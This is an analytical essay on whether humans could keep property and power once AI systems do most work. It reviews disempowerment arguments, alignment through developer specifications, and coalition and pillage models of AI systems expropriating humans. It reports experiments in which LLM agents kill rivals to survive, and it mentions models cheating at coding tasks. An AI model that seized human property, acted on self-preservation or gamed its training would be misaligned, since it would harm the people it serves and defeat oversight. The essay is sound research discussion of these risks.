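Humans might stay rich but have less and less say in how the economy works, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, humans would struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because companies switch from human customers to more profitable ones.

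Companies could keep serving humans even if humans made up only a small share of the market. In the dilution example, humans own only 1.5% of total wealth, but their wealth is more than four times what it was at the start. If their spending grew in proportion, farms and hospitals would have more human money to compete for. The greater danger is that land and energy would cost so much that companies could no longer supply food at a price humans could afford.

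None of this requires AI systems to seek power or disobey anyone. A company automates because its rivals do, and a government buys AI weapons because other governments have them. Kulveit and colleagues think these pressures reinforce each other, since companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would not drift passively towards disaster. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. He would expect conflict and organised opposition, which could slow or reverse the process. People also respond to what they think is coming. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the same way, the expectation of very advanced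 AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

This objection is most convincing for the early stages, when a strike would still hurt employers and soldiers could still refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might later detect and stop a protest before it began. Resistance also wouldn't necessarily protect property, because a movement of people who had lost their jobs might well demand the wealth of human shareholders.

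### Powerful humans who use AI

Some writers call the loss of incentives to look after people the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. Many of these writers worry more about a small group of humans controlling obedient AI systems than about AI systems with goals of their own. They see democracy as the best safeguard, but only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

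Part of this argument is that money can't reliably buy talent today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. If AI systems could do the work of the best engineers, anyone who could afford enough computers could run thousands of copies of them. People with talent but no money would lose their main way of overtaking the rich, and those who were already rich when AI took over the work might remain the richest forever.

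The aristocrats' story suggests instead that existing owners will gradually decline. The two predictions differ mainly in who receives the earnings of AI systems. If the systems keep their wages and invest them, they could become richer than their former owners. If humans own the systems, those humans receive the earnings, and the largest owners may become even richer relative to everyone else.

Trammell and Patel analyze the economics of the case where humans remain the owners. In the past, machines needed workers, and a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, each new machine added less to output and workers became more valuable, which raised wages and limited inequality. If robots can do the workers' jobs, extra capital stays useful however much of it there is, and nearly all income eventually goes to whoever owns the capital.

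They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, to estimate how unequal incomes could become. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same return, income would be as unequal as wealth, and its coefficient would rise to 0.75. The highest on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality could then keep growing, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns.

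Trammell and Patel propose a steep worldwide tax on capital, especially on large inheritances. It would have to apply almost everywhere, because capital can move very quickly in a fast-growing economy. If an investor with equal amounts in two countries earns 100% a year and reinvests all her earnings in the one with lower taxes, within a year she will have at least twice as much there as in the other.

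Critics objected strongly that their essay took for granted that humans would go on owning the capital, making sensible decisions about it and having their claims respected. If AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will be the best investors, so they will end up with most of it. If they aren't, it is unclear why they would enforce the claims of far less capable humans. A commenter who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* also expected the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

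The critics were less troubled by inequality itself. They thought a person with an income of $10 million a year needn't mind somebody else owning a galaxy, as long as both could count on a stable government. They also noted that a heavy tax on wealth fails to respect property. If the economy had grown enormously, a very small tax would keep every human comfortable, but someone would have to be willing and able to collect it.

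Given these objections, the model of inequality that Trammell and Patel explore can describe how property would be divided among humans, but not whether AI systems would let humans keep it. The objections don't refute the economics, since Trammell and Patel set out only to explore what would follow from the model.

The dispute is sharper over whether ordinary people could keep political power. Trammell and Patel argue that people have power if they are needed for production or can cause enough destruction, and that AI may give more people that destructive ability. The commenter replied that biological weapons kill humans, not data centres, so they would threaten a state less as it came to rely on machines. Such a state might also see a large population capable of making these weapons as a danger to reduce. The reply is persuasive if machines run the government, but as long as humans run it,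 they have as much to fear from these weapons as anyone else.

Voters might redistribute wealth long before they needed to threaten anyone. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that voters may tolerate great fortunes today because they think capitalism needs them for growth, but might be much less tolerant of immortal billionaires who did no work. Whether their votes counted would depend on whom the AI systems obeyed. The essay suggests that governments could ask companies to make their systems put the elected government above the company. A simple request from the White House might be enough now, but getting companies to agree could be much harder once their systems were powerful enough to ignore it.

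It may be hard to tell whether humans or AI systems are in control. An heiress might legally own a company whose AI managers make every decision, give her explanations she can't check and write the letters she signs. On paper, a human would be getting richer at other people's expense, even if she had little idea what the company was doing.

Assadi's hierarchy of AI systems would offer little protection against a human elite with obedient AI. A system that owns nothing and aims only to follow instructions has no savings to lose, and would carry out an eviction if its owner told it to. Better methods of making AI systems obedient would therefore reduce the risk that the systems take human property for themselves, but would let their owners take more from everyone else.

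## Whether the values of AI systems would protect humans

Developers could try to make AI systems that care about people in general instead of just obeying their owners. Some writers think this matters much more than property law or incentives, because the most powerful AI systems may respect the law only while it serves their goals. If those systems care about humans, they will look after people who do no work, whatever the law is.

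Even a faint preference for human survival might be enough to keep people alive, since the builders of the solar collectors in Yudkowsky's example could spare the Earth by giving up very little sunlight. But a system could care about people's welfare, their wishes or their legal rights, and its treatment of property could vary greatly depending on which of these it cared about.

### What an aligned AI system would do with property

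In an online debate in 2026, people argued about whether owning shares and land would still matter once AI was far more capable than humans. One side thought it wouldn't, because a misaligned system would leave humans nothing and a system acting in humanity's interests would redistribute all the wealth. The other side thought AI systems might keep the existing property rules, because their developers would have told them to obey the law.

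Suppose three people who can't work for a living own property worth 980, 20 and nothing, and a person needs property worth 50 to live on the income. An AI system that divides everything equally leaves each of them with 333, which is enough to live on. A system that preserves existing property leaves only the first person with enough. A system that follows the law may or may not tax the first person to support the others, depending on the law.

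An AI system that cares about people could therefore carry out the largest expropriation in history. The first person would lose two-thirds of her property but keep a comfortable income. The other two, like the quarter of Americans who have no wealth, have more to fear from a system devoted to property rights than from one that cares about people.

One critic asked readers to imagine being a superintelligent system. The system could keep the universe and use it as it liked, or hand it over to a much less capable species that had built the system by trial and error and might one day replace it. The critic thought the system would obviously keep the universe. But that conclusion depends on the system having its own plans. A system that mainly wanted humans to do well would have less reason to keep the universe from them, although it might doubt that they would use it wisely.

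### Following the developer's rules

AI developers write documents, often called specifications, that set out how their models should behave, and they train the models to follow them. One participant in the debate thought future systems might follow such a document in the spirit the company intended. It would probably tell them to serve their users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, as one might instruct a good remote worker. Developers might have little time to write anything very different before the systems went from good remote workers to far more capable than humans. The new economy would then grow out of the old one, and money could keep its value. The people who run AI companies and governments also tend to be rich and would not want to abolish their own property.

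This kind of protection doesn't require AI systems to want anything for themselves. According to one critic, OpenAI's specification forbids models to accumulate resources as a goal. A system that obeyed this rule would have none of the selfish reasons for protecting owners that Assadi relies on, so the safety of human property would depend entirely on the specification.

Several people doubted that training would make systems follow the document so faithfully. Current models sometimes cheat at programming tasks, even though their developers don't want them to. A defender replied that models generally do follow the specification, and that they cheat at programming because training has rewarded it. This is plausible, but it also supports the critics' worry. If a system learns whatever its training actually rewards, a mistake in training could teach it that taking property is sometimes acceptable.

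Another objection was that developers write these documents for chatbots. The documents deal mainly with requests that a model should refuse, while a system that managed much of the economy would face choices that no chatbot faces. The same critic noted that OpenAI's document tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and thought this contradicted the idea that they would uphold property rights. It isn't quite a contradiction, since a system can obey property law without enforcing it. But someone has to enforce the law, and in a post-labour economy AI systems may be the only ones left to do it.

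Yudkowsky thinks the hard part of alignment is getting a powerful system to do any task without terrible side effects, and that teaching it morality is a smaller problem. His example is copying a strawberry cell for cell without destroying the world. If he is right, developers would struggle to build a system that reliably respected property law, even though that requires much less than kindness does.

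A specification also protects people only until somebody rewrites it. The participants disagreed about whether the head of an AI company could secretly make its systems serve him alone. One who doubted it compared him to a hospital chief executive who wanted to poison the 1% of patients he disliked, and argued that too many people would have to help. This participant added that alignment researchers have left OpenAI before to found competitors. Others answered that each step of such a plot could look harmless. For example, if the systems obeyed whichever version of the specification carried the company's digital signature, someone with the signing key could publish a new version at the last moment. A company might also put its own interests ahead of everyone else's, and its staff would then have less reason to object.

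### How long affection for humans might last

Training might also give AI systems a real liking for people. On AXRP, Assadi suggested that AI systems will probably love humans, at least at first, somewhat as people love dogs. He thinks Claude already does. Filan replied that Claude is little evidence about models from other companies, such as Grok or Gemini. Assadi accepted that Claude is weak evidence about the values of future systems, but thought it showed that developers can make a system that loves humans. Filan added that they can do this at about today's level of capability.

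Assadi didn't want his argument to depend on dogs, and the comparison offers little reassurance to people who own property. Most Westerners who eat pigs would refuse to eat a dog, but dogs own nothing, and people decide where dogs live and whether they breed. AI systems that loved humans the way people love dogs might keep them safe and well fed but see no reason to leave them in charge of land or companies.

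Assadi also expects value drift to erode the affection, because neither a brain nor an AI system stores its values separately, where they could stay the same while everything else changed. He thinks alignment would protect humans at first, and property law would gradually take over that role.

The more AI systems spend on kindness to humans, the faster competition would remove that kindness. Suppose two equally rich groups of AI systems earn 30% a year on their wealth. One gives 1% of its income to humans and reinvests the rest, so its wealth grows by 29.7% a year. The other reinvests everything. After 100 years the generous group still owns about 44% of their combined wealth, and after 1,000 years about 9%. If it gave away 10% of its income instead, its share would fall to about 9% within 100 years. Competition alone would therefore take a very long time to eliminate inexpensive kindness.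 Mistakes in training, or changes in what customers want from AI systems, could eliminate it much faster.

Drifting values could also change the law, since AI systems would probably interpret and enforce it, and might write it. A new generation of AI systems with different values could tax land more heavily or stop enforcing old contracts. Assadi could answer that property law would hold as long as AI systems feared for their own property, even if they didn't like humans.

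This makes the law a more reliable protection than affection, but values could drift in ways that remove the fear. AI systems might stop minding replacement, as newer Claude models seem to have done, or start spending all their income at once. They might also come to see humans as so unlike themselves that seizing human property would not alarm them. AI systems would then no longer defend the law, even if none had become hostile to humans.

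Human values drift too. Most older people keep their savings even though they hand over nearly all their power to younger people, who may disagree with them about a great deal. But one participant in another online discussion pointed out that societies have had thousands of years to work out how one generation should hand over power to the next. They have never handed over power to AI systems, and may get only one attempt.

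Another participant in that discussion wanted to deny AI systems property rights until developers were confident that the systems shared citizens' values. The participant feared that a moderately powerful system could use its rights to become much more powerful, until conflict with humans posed no risk to it and trade with them offered no benefit. The reply was that some rights might make a misaligned system more willing to cooperate. Assadi's concern about drift suggests a further problem with waiting, because a test of values would cover only the systems tested, and successors with different values might inherit their property.

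### Whether present models have consistent values

Values can protect humans only if they are stable enough to guide what a system does. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for such values in language models by checking whether their choices across many scenarios are consistent. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If the choices are consistent enough, a utility function can summarise them. The paper reports that models' values become more coherent as the models become more capable. It also warns that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer the model once it acts more independently.

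Coherent values could be good or bad for humans. A system whose stable goals included human welfare would protect unproductive people more reliably than one whose goals changed with every conversation. Assadi also makes consistent goals the condition for giving a system property rights. But stated preferences are weak evidence of how a system would act, because stating them requires no sacrifice. For example, a model can answer that it would give up money to save a stranger when it has no money.

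### A taste for text written by AI

AI systems might more easily agree on a rule that excluded human owners if they already favoured each other over humans. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested for such a bias in *AI-AI Bias*, adapting a study in which Swedish employers received identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. They asked a language model to recommend one of two products or one of two scientific papers. Both options were the same item, but a human had described one and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 the other. The researchers showed each pair in both orders. The table gives the share of choices that went to the item GPT-4 had described.

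| Who chose | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 53% | 52% |
| Human research assistants | 28% | 60% |

For products, most of the models strongly preferred GPT-4's descriptions, while the human judges usually preferred those written by humans. For papers, the human judges also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts, which may simply be better, and Laurito and colleagues call that result inconclusive. The human sample was small. The models could show the bias without recognising the author, because a preference for GPT-4's style would lead to the same choices.

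A larger version of the study appeared in 2025, with five models that both wrote the descriptions and chose between them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used its 21,828 valid choices to test whether models favour their own writing in particular. After he adjusted for how often all the models chose each writer's text and how often each model chose AI text in general, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true figure could be zero. The test would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. By comparison, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than human judges did. Żatuchin, the sole author, also lists an affiliation with the company Rankfor.AI.

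The models' shared preference for AI writing fits better with the division between AI systems and humans that Yudkowsky and Soares expect than a preference by each model for only its own writing would. In that case, a human would have been no worse off than a rival model. But the models preferred a style, and a human landlord can get the same advantage by asking GPT-4 to write her advertisement. The experiment also gave the models no chance to take anything from anyone and didn't tell them who owned the products.

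In a typical run, the order of the two texts alone decided the model's choice for about 40% of the items. This hides part of any real preference, because a model that always picks the first text will pick each text equally often when each pair is shown in both orders, and so will seem to have no preference.

AI systems' bias toward AI-written text is more relevant to gradual losses than to seizure. If AI systems did most of the buying and chose offers written by AI nine times out of ten, human owners who wrote their own would struggle to find tenants or customers. They would lose income without anyone breaking or changing a law. Laurito and colleagues suggest that paying for AI-written text could become a kind of tax on taking part in the market. They also worry that human sellers might not have access to the best writing models.

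### Robbery and sharing under scarcity

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests agents that live on a grid, use up energy with every step and die when it runs out. An agent can give energy to another agent, or kill it and take what it has. The instructions explain these rules but do not tell the agents to survive.

In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more energy anywhere. An agent that stood still used one unit per step, so it could last for about 20 steps. Killing the other agent at the start would have bought it about 20 more. Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models, including these six:

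| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |

The test removes nearly all the incentives that might protect a weak owner, because it has no law, no profitable trade and no chance that a robber will later be robbed. The models all faced the same choice, yet GPT-4o usually killed the other agent and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave it energy. This difference is some support for the view that AI systems' values matter more than their incentives.

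When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. If one sentence can change a model's behaviour that much, a different one might lead a generous model to rob others.

The test also seems to have used only six trials per condition, since every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

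It is also unclear whether any of the models feared death. An agent's energy is a number in its instructions, and nothing happens to the model when that number reaches zero. Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned survival strategies from human writing, which contains many of them. One agent wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." That sounds like science fiction, and the model may only have been continuing such a story. A system that really owned property and could lose it might behave differently.

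In another test, each agent had instructions to fetch some treasure. GPT-4o went for the treasure every time when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path crossed a zone of deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time in both cases. Assadi's argument depends on AI systems looking after their own interests, and these three models put the task first. Systems that behave this way are unlikely to go on strike over land that belongs to someone else.

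### Submitting to a protector

An older experiment let agents create something like a government. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) drew on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people would accept an absolute ruler to escape a war of all against all. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. In the basic version, nine agents each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate one unit of food a day. Every day an agent could farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent. The victim could fight back or submit. An agent that submitted let the robber take its food or land from then on, in exchange for protection against everyone else.

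At first, the agents often robbed each other. In one typical run, all of them had submitted to a single ruler by day 21. Across 85 runs, which included many variations, robbery fell from 39% of actions before this submission to less than 4% after it. Farming rose from 48% to 74%, and trade from 13% to 23%.

The researchers had built much of this into the experiment. Their instructions described the agents as self-centred and free of any ethical restraint, so it isn't surprising that no agent ever gave anything away. An agent that submitted could not change its mind, and its subordinates automatically came under the new ruler. The result also depended on technical settings. When the researchers limited the model to its more probable responses, the agents did nothing but rob and fight. Agents that could remember only one day took much longer to accept a ruler, or never did.

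Property was not secure even in the peaceful runs. A ruler could rob its subordinates at any time, and they had no right to resist. Rulers rarely robbed them, but agents were instructed to value glory highly, and robbing subordinates brought no glory under the rules.

The agents were also nearly equal. An agent two standard deviations stronger than its opponent won only about 60% of their fights. All of the agents could farm, so a ruler's subjects could feed themselves and produce something worth taking. The experiment did not include agents that could neither farm nor fight, a position humans might be in in a post-labour economy.

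## What formal models of coalitions say about who gets expropriated

Economists have built mathematical models of groups without courts or police, in which the strong can rob or remove the weak. Their models offer a way to test Assadi's claim that AI systems would spare humans for fear of being next. They weren't designed for AI, and much of the research is about dictatorships. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys its findings on palace coups, revolutions and rulers who give loyal followers jobs that require competence. But AI systems might share a problem with the members of a junta, each of whom could gain from a purge and then fall victim to the next one.

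### Purges that stop

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model a group in which each member has a fixed amount of power. Members who together hold more than half of the group's power can remove everyone else. Those they remove lose everything and cannot return. The survivors then face the same choice, and nobody can make a binding promise about what happens next. Each member's first priority is to survive, and the second is to hold as large a share of the survivors' power as possible.

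Before joining a purge, a member therefore has to work out whether it would survive the next one. If two members of unequal power removed everyone else, the stronger would have more than half of the remaining power and would remove the weaker. The weaker member can foresee this, so it refuses to take part.

Three members with powers of 5, 4 and 3 form a self-enforcing coalition, meaning a group that is strong enough to rule and in which no subgroup could then profitably turn on the rest. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker is safer if all three stay. In this model a junta can therefore stop shrinking at three members, whereas an older account predicted that plots would continue until one man was left.

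The model doesn't include property, but removal can represent total expropriation. In the table below, each AI system is named by its power, and humans act as a single player whose power might come from votes, weapons or control over machines.

| AI systems | Humans' power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI-5 and AI-4 | 1.5 | Everyone stays |
| AI-5 and AI-4 | 0.5 | AI-5 removes everyone else |
| AI-5, AI-4 and AI-3 | 0.1 | The AI systems remove the humans |
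| AI-5, AI-4 and AI-3 | 1.5 | AI-4, AI-3 and the humans remove AI-5 |

In the first case, AI-5 has a power of 5, AI-4 has 4, and the humans have 1.5. Total power is 10.5, so a purge needs more than 5.25, and AI-5 can't manage it alone. AI-5 could remove the humans with AI-4's help, but AI-4 refuses because it would be removed next. AI-4 and the humans have 5.5 between them, enough to remove AI-5, but the humans refuse because AI-4 would then remove them. Everyone therefore stays, and AI-4 protects the humans only to avoid being removed itself.

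If the humans have only 0.5, the total is 9.5 and AI-5 holds more than half of it. AI-4 still has reason to protect the humans, but even together they are too weak to stop AI-5.

Adding AI-3 makes AI-4 safe without making humans at 0.1 any safer. The three AI systems can remove the humans and remain stable, with none of them at risk of being removed next, because AI-3 now protects AI-4 from AI-5, as the humans did before.

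Humans with a power of 1.5 do much better with the same three AI systems. A coalition of AI-4, AI-3 and the humans would have 8.5 of the total power of 13.5 and would be stable without AI-5. The three AI systems would also be stable without the humans. But AI-4 would have 47% of the power in the coalition with the humans and only 33% in the one with AI-5, and AI-3 would also have a larger share with the humans. AI-4 and AI-3 therefore side with the humans, and AI-5 loses everything despite being the strongest player.

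In all of these examples, humans are safe if their power is at least 1, which is the gap between one AI system and the next. Below that, removing them doesn't unsettle anyone who could prevent it. This only partly supports Assadi, who thinks humans would be safe even if they could not fight at all. Some AI systems in the model do protect humans for fear of being removed next, but they do so because they need the humans' help in a fight.

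The humans' protection also depends on AI systems being unable to make binding promises. When humans have a power of 1.5, AI-5 would like to promise AI-4 safety after the humans are purged. If AI-4 could rely on this promise, it would accept, because its share of power would rise from 38% to 44%. A treaty bot that enforced such promises would therefore remove AI-4's reason to protect the humans.

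The model also leaves out growth and decline in power. If AI-5 and AI-4 both doubled their power while humans stayed at 1.5, AI-5 would have 10 out of 19.5, more than half, and could remove everyone else. This could happen without either system becoming more hostile to humans, because the gap between the two systems would have grown from 1 to 2, which is more than humans' 1.5 could fill.

Decline could instead give AI systems a reason to keep weak allies. Suppose AI-5, AI-4 and AI-3 share the world with humans, whose power is 0.2. The three AI systems can remove the humans today without immediate danger. But if they do, and AI-3 later becomes obsolete and its power falls to 0.9, AI-5 will have just over half of the remaining power and will remove the others. If the humans were still there, total power would be 10.1 and AI-5 would have just under half. An AI-4 that foresaw this would want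 to keep the humans.

This finely balanced calculation assumes that everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is. In the example with humans at 0.5, AI-5 is certain to win. In practice, it might have only a 60% chance of winning and lose everything if it failed. Since it already holds 53% of the power, a cautious system might choose not to fight. Uncertainty would protect humans less at 0.1, because three AI systems acting together would be almost certain of the result.

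The model also leaves out production. In it, a purge destroys nothing and nobody works less because of it, so the economic collapse that Assadi fears can't happen. The winners can take either all of someone's property or none of it.

### Refusing a step because of where it leads

The same three economists studied a wider class of changes in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In one of their examples, an elite ruling under an absolute monarchy would be better off in the short run with a constitutional monarchy. But that would give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least, so a patient elite keeps the absolute monarchy.

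AI systems might refuse to rob humans for the same reason. Suppose an A system has an income of 10 a year. Its income would rise to 11 if AI systems took everything humans own, but it would fall permanently to 2 if they later took the savings of obsolete AI systems as well. The A system therefore has to weigh a small early gain against a large later loss.

Whether the A system would protect humans depends on how soon the later seizure would follow the first. If it came a year later, the system would protect them as long as it valued next year's income at more than 11% of this year's. With a delay of ten years, it would have to value each year's income at more than 80% of the previous year's. With a delay of fifty years, the threshold rises to about 96%, so only a very patient system would object. The A system would also need enough power, alone or with allies, to block the change.

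Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also find that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives to it are unstable. People who would prefer an alternative accept what they have because they don't expect the alternative to last. This protects humans if robbing them would lead to further seizures, but not if AI systems could switch to a rule that covered only AI systems and expected that rule to last. AI-5, AI-4 and AI-3 are in that position when humans have a power of 0.1.

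The 2012 model is more flexible than the earlier one, because the researcher can assign any income to each arrangement and can include partial seizure as one of the arrangements. But the researcher needs a reason from outside the model for choosing an income of 2 in the example. The model can be used to work out what follows if A systems expect later robbery, but not whether they should expect it.

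### Pillage and the balance of power

Robbery can also change who is strong, because robbers can use what they steal. *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) models a world in which any coalition can rob any weaker one. The robbery always succeeds, and the stronger coalition loses nothing by doing so. There is no law, and property lasts only where power happens to be balanced.

MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat (2015), in *Pillage games with multiple stable sets*, set out the rule for who wins when someone proposes a new distribution of wealth. Those who would gain fight those who would lose, and everyone else stays out. The gainers win if they have more power. In Jordan's leading example, a coalition's power is its wealth.

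Suppose a rich AI system owns 50% of all wealth, a poorer one owns 25% and humans own 25%. The rich system can rob the humans if the poorer one doesn't intervene. It will then have 75% and can rob the poorer system too. If the poorer system foresees this, it joins the humans from the start. Together they have 50%, exactly enough to hold off the rich system. This is very close to Assadi's argument, in which a third party defends the victim to avoid being next.

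But now suppose one AI system owns 50%, another owns 49%, and humans own 1%. The system with 49% still has to stop its rival from taking the humans' 1%, because that would give the rival a majority. But the system protecting the humans can take their 1% itself. Each AI system would then own 50%, so neither could rob the other, and the one that started with 50% would have no reason to interfere.

Jordan describes a lasting balance of power with a stable set. This is a collection of distributions with two properties. No distribution in the collection can give way to another one in it, and every distribution outside the collection can give way to one inside. When wealth is power and there are three owners, the stable set contains three kinds of distribution:

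- One owner has everything.
- Two owners have half each.
- One owner has half and the others have a quarter each.

The pattern continues with more owners, for example with shares of a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth. Unless one owner has everything, every share is a half, a quarter, an eighth or a smaller fraction reached by further halving, and at least two owners tie for the smallest share. Humans who owned an eighth could therefore be safe if an AI system also owned an eighth, but they could not be safe if they held the smallest share and no AI system held an equally small one.

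Weak owners' safety can also depend on exactly how wealth is divided among them. MacKenzie and colleagues construct a game with one powerful owner, whose strength is 10, and three weak ones. In four distributions, the weak owners have a strength of 3 each plus 1 for holding all the wealth, which totals 10 and is just enough to resist. In every other distribution, the powerful owner can take everything, so a small transfer among the weak could ruin all of them. MacKenzie and colleagues designed the game to show that a pillage game can have more than one stable set. It doesn't indicate how often such cases would arise, but it does show that fear of a common enemy is not enough to keep weak owners safe.

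The original pillage game also takes the amount of wealth as given. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) adds production and finds that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient distribution (one where nobody could gain without someone else losing). A looser definition of stability, the legitimate set, can support all of them for many kinds of power.

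### Robbers who become better targets

A third party might restrain a robber without caring about the victim. Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024), in *The Emergence of Enforcement*, ask how anyone could come to enforce property rights in a world governed only by force. Their model includes production and allows robbers to take only part of what someone owns. Robbery takes effort, but robbing someone who has just robbed others takes less effort.

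In a numerical example, two agents have 100 each, or 110 each if they cooperate. The stronger agent can instead prepare to rob the weaker one. Its best choice is to take 80, which requires effort worth 60, so it ends up with 100 + 80 − 60 = 120. This is more than the 110 it would get by cooperating, so cooperation fails.

Suppose a third agent, the top agent, is stronger than both the middle agent and the weak agent. If the two lower agents cooperate, the top agent takes 40 from each and leaves them with 70. If the middle agent robs the weak agent, the top agent loses least by robbing only the middle agent, and takes 120. The middle agent is then left with 100 + 80 − 60 − 120 = 0, so it does better by not robbing the weak agent.

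These figures use the paper's cost formula. The text of its example puts the cost of taking 80 at 40 in some places and 60 in another, but the middle agent does best by sparing the weak one with either figure.

In this example, the middle agent spares the weak agent even if the weak agent does no useful work, which is encouraging for humans who don't work. Suppose the weak agent is human and cooperation with her produces nothing, so the middle agent has 100 instead of 110. It keeps 60 if it spares her and nothing if it robs her. Filan's objection that robbing unproductive people doesn't reduce output does not apply here, because the middle agent's restraint comes entirely from fear of the top agent.

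The top agent has nobody to fear, though, and still takes 40 from the human. She could lose more, because the top agent benefits equally from taking 40 from each of the others or all 80 from her. If it took all 80 from her, the middle agent would still have a reason not to rob her too, but she would have only 20 left.

More owners can make the burden on each lighter. With 80 owners below it, the top agent could take 1 from each, more like a modest tax than a robbery. Anderlini and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and one is above all the others, there is always an equilibrium in which only the top agent robs, however the others rank among themselves.

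The ranking also affects whether worse outcomes are possible. Only a few agents can be robbers in any equilibrium if all agents are ranked without ties, but when many share the same rank below the top agent, nearly all of them may rob those beneath them.

This could happen with the same numbers. Suppose 100 equally strong AI systems stand directly below the top one, and each could rob one human. If a single system robs its human, the top system takes 120 from it, leaving it with nothing. But if all 100 do so and the top system spreads its theft evenly over them, each loses 1.2 and ends up with 118.8, more than the 110 it would have if it refused to take part. Robbing a human leaves a system better off than refusing if at least 13 systems do it.

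Both outcomes are equilibria, so the AI systems would be in a coordination game. Each would spare its human if it expected the others to spare theirs, and rob her if it expected most of them to rob theirs. Assadi's tiers might therefore protect humans well if each contained only a few systems, but badly if each contained many equals. This interdependence also makes the chain reaction Filan worried about more dangerous, because the first robbers would reduce the risk for those who followed.

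These results depend on stolen wealth making the thief an easier target. Anderlini and colleagues argue that this is plausible for goods that people can store and carry. They cite evidence that cereals led to complex states, while roots and tubers, which are harder to store, did not. Much of what AI systems might own, such as shares and money, would be easier to store than grain.

A robber could also spend its loot on defence. Anderlini and colleagues leave this out because they want to explain how order begins, before anyone has elaborate defences. An AI system that seized data centres would be a richer target, but it would also have more computing power to protect itself. When wealth is power, as in Jordan's leading example, each successful robbery makes the next one easier. Whether AI systems would be deterred from robbing humans depends heavily on whether the loot does more to attract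 attackers or to help the robber fend them off.

### How much obsolescence could deter

The pillage and enforcement models are about weak owners who might lose their property to stronger ones. Assadi's argument also involves the savings that an AI system will need once it can no longer earn a living. None of these models includes obsolescence. The following calculation, which does not come from any published work, adds it in the simplest way possible.

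Suppose humans own a share *s* of all wealth, and AI systems take it and divide it among themselves in proportion to what each already owns. If *s* is 10%, the AI systems already own the other 90%, so each gains 10/90 of its wealth, or about 11%. In general, each gains *s* / (1 − *s*) of its wealth.

The system has to weigh this gain against the chance that it will later lose its own savings. Let *h* be its yearly chance of becoming obsolete, and *r* its discount rate minus the growth rate of its wealth. Discounting has the same effect as a yearly chance *r* that its savings will stop mattering to it. The chance that obsolescence comes first is h / (h + r), which is one half if both are 5% a year.

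Finally, let *q* be the chance that a rule allowing seizure from humans spreads to obsolete AI systems. Each AI system does better by sparing humans if

q × h / (h + r) > s / (1 − s)

The table shows how large *q* has to be for humans to be safe.

| Humans' share of wealth | Gain to each AI system | Obsolescence unlikely (h is a ninth of r) | h equals r | Obsolescence likely (h is nine times r) |
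|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 11% | Never safe | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 33% | Never safe | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 100% | Never safe | Never safe | Never safe |

If *h* equals *r*, a 22% chance that the rule will spread is enough to protect humans who own 10% of everything, and a 2% chance is enough if they own 1%. If they own half, fear of obsolescence can never protect them, because an AI system would double its wealth by robbing them and can't lose more than it already has.

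The calculation assumes that AI systems immediately spend what they expropriate, so only their original savings are at risk. If they saved what they took, they would have slightly more to lose, and the 22% would fall to 20%.

Humans would thus be in most danger while they still owned a large part of the economy. But they would probably also have more power at that stage, and AI systems might still need their work. The hardest period could come later, if humans had lost their usefulness and power but still had most of their wealth. Assadi expects humans' share of the economy to shrink as AI systems save and invest, but it may not shrink before humans become helpless.

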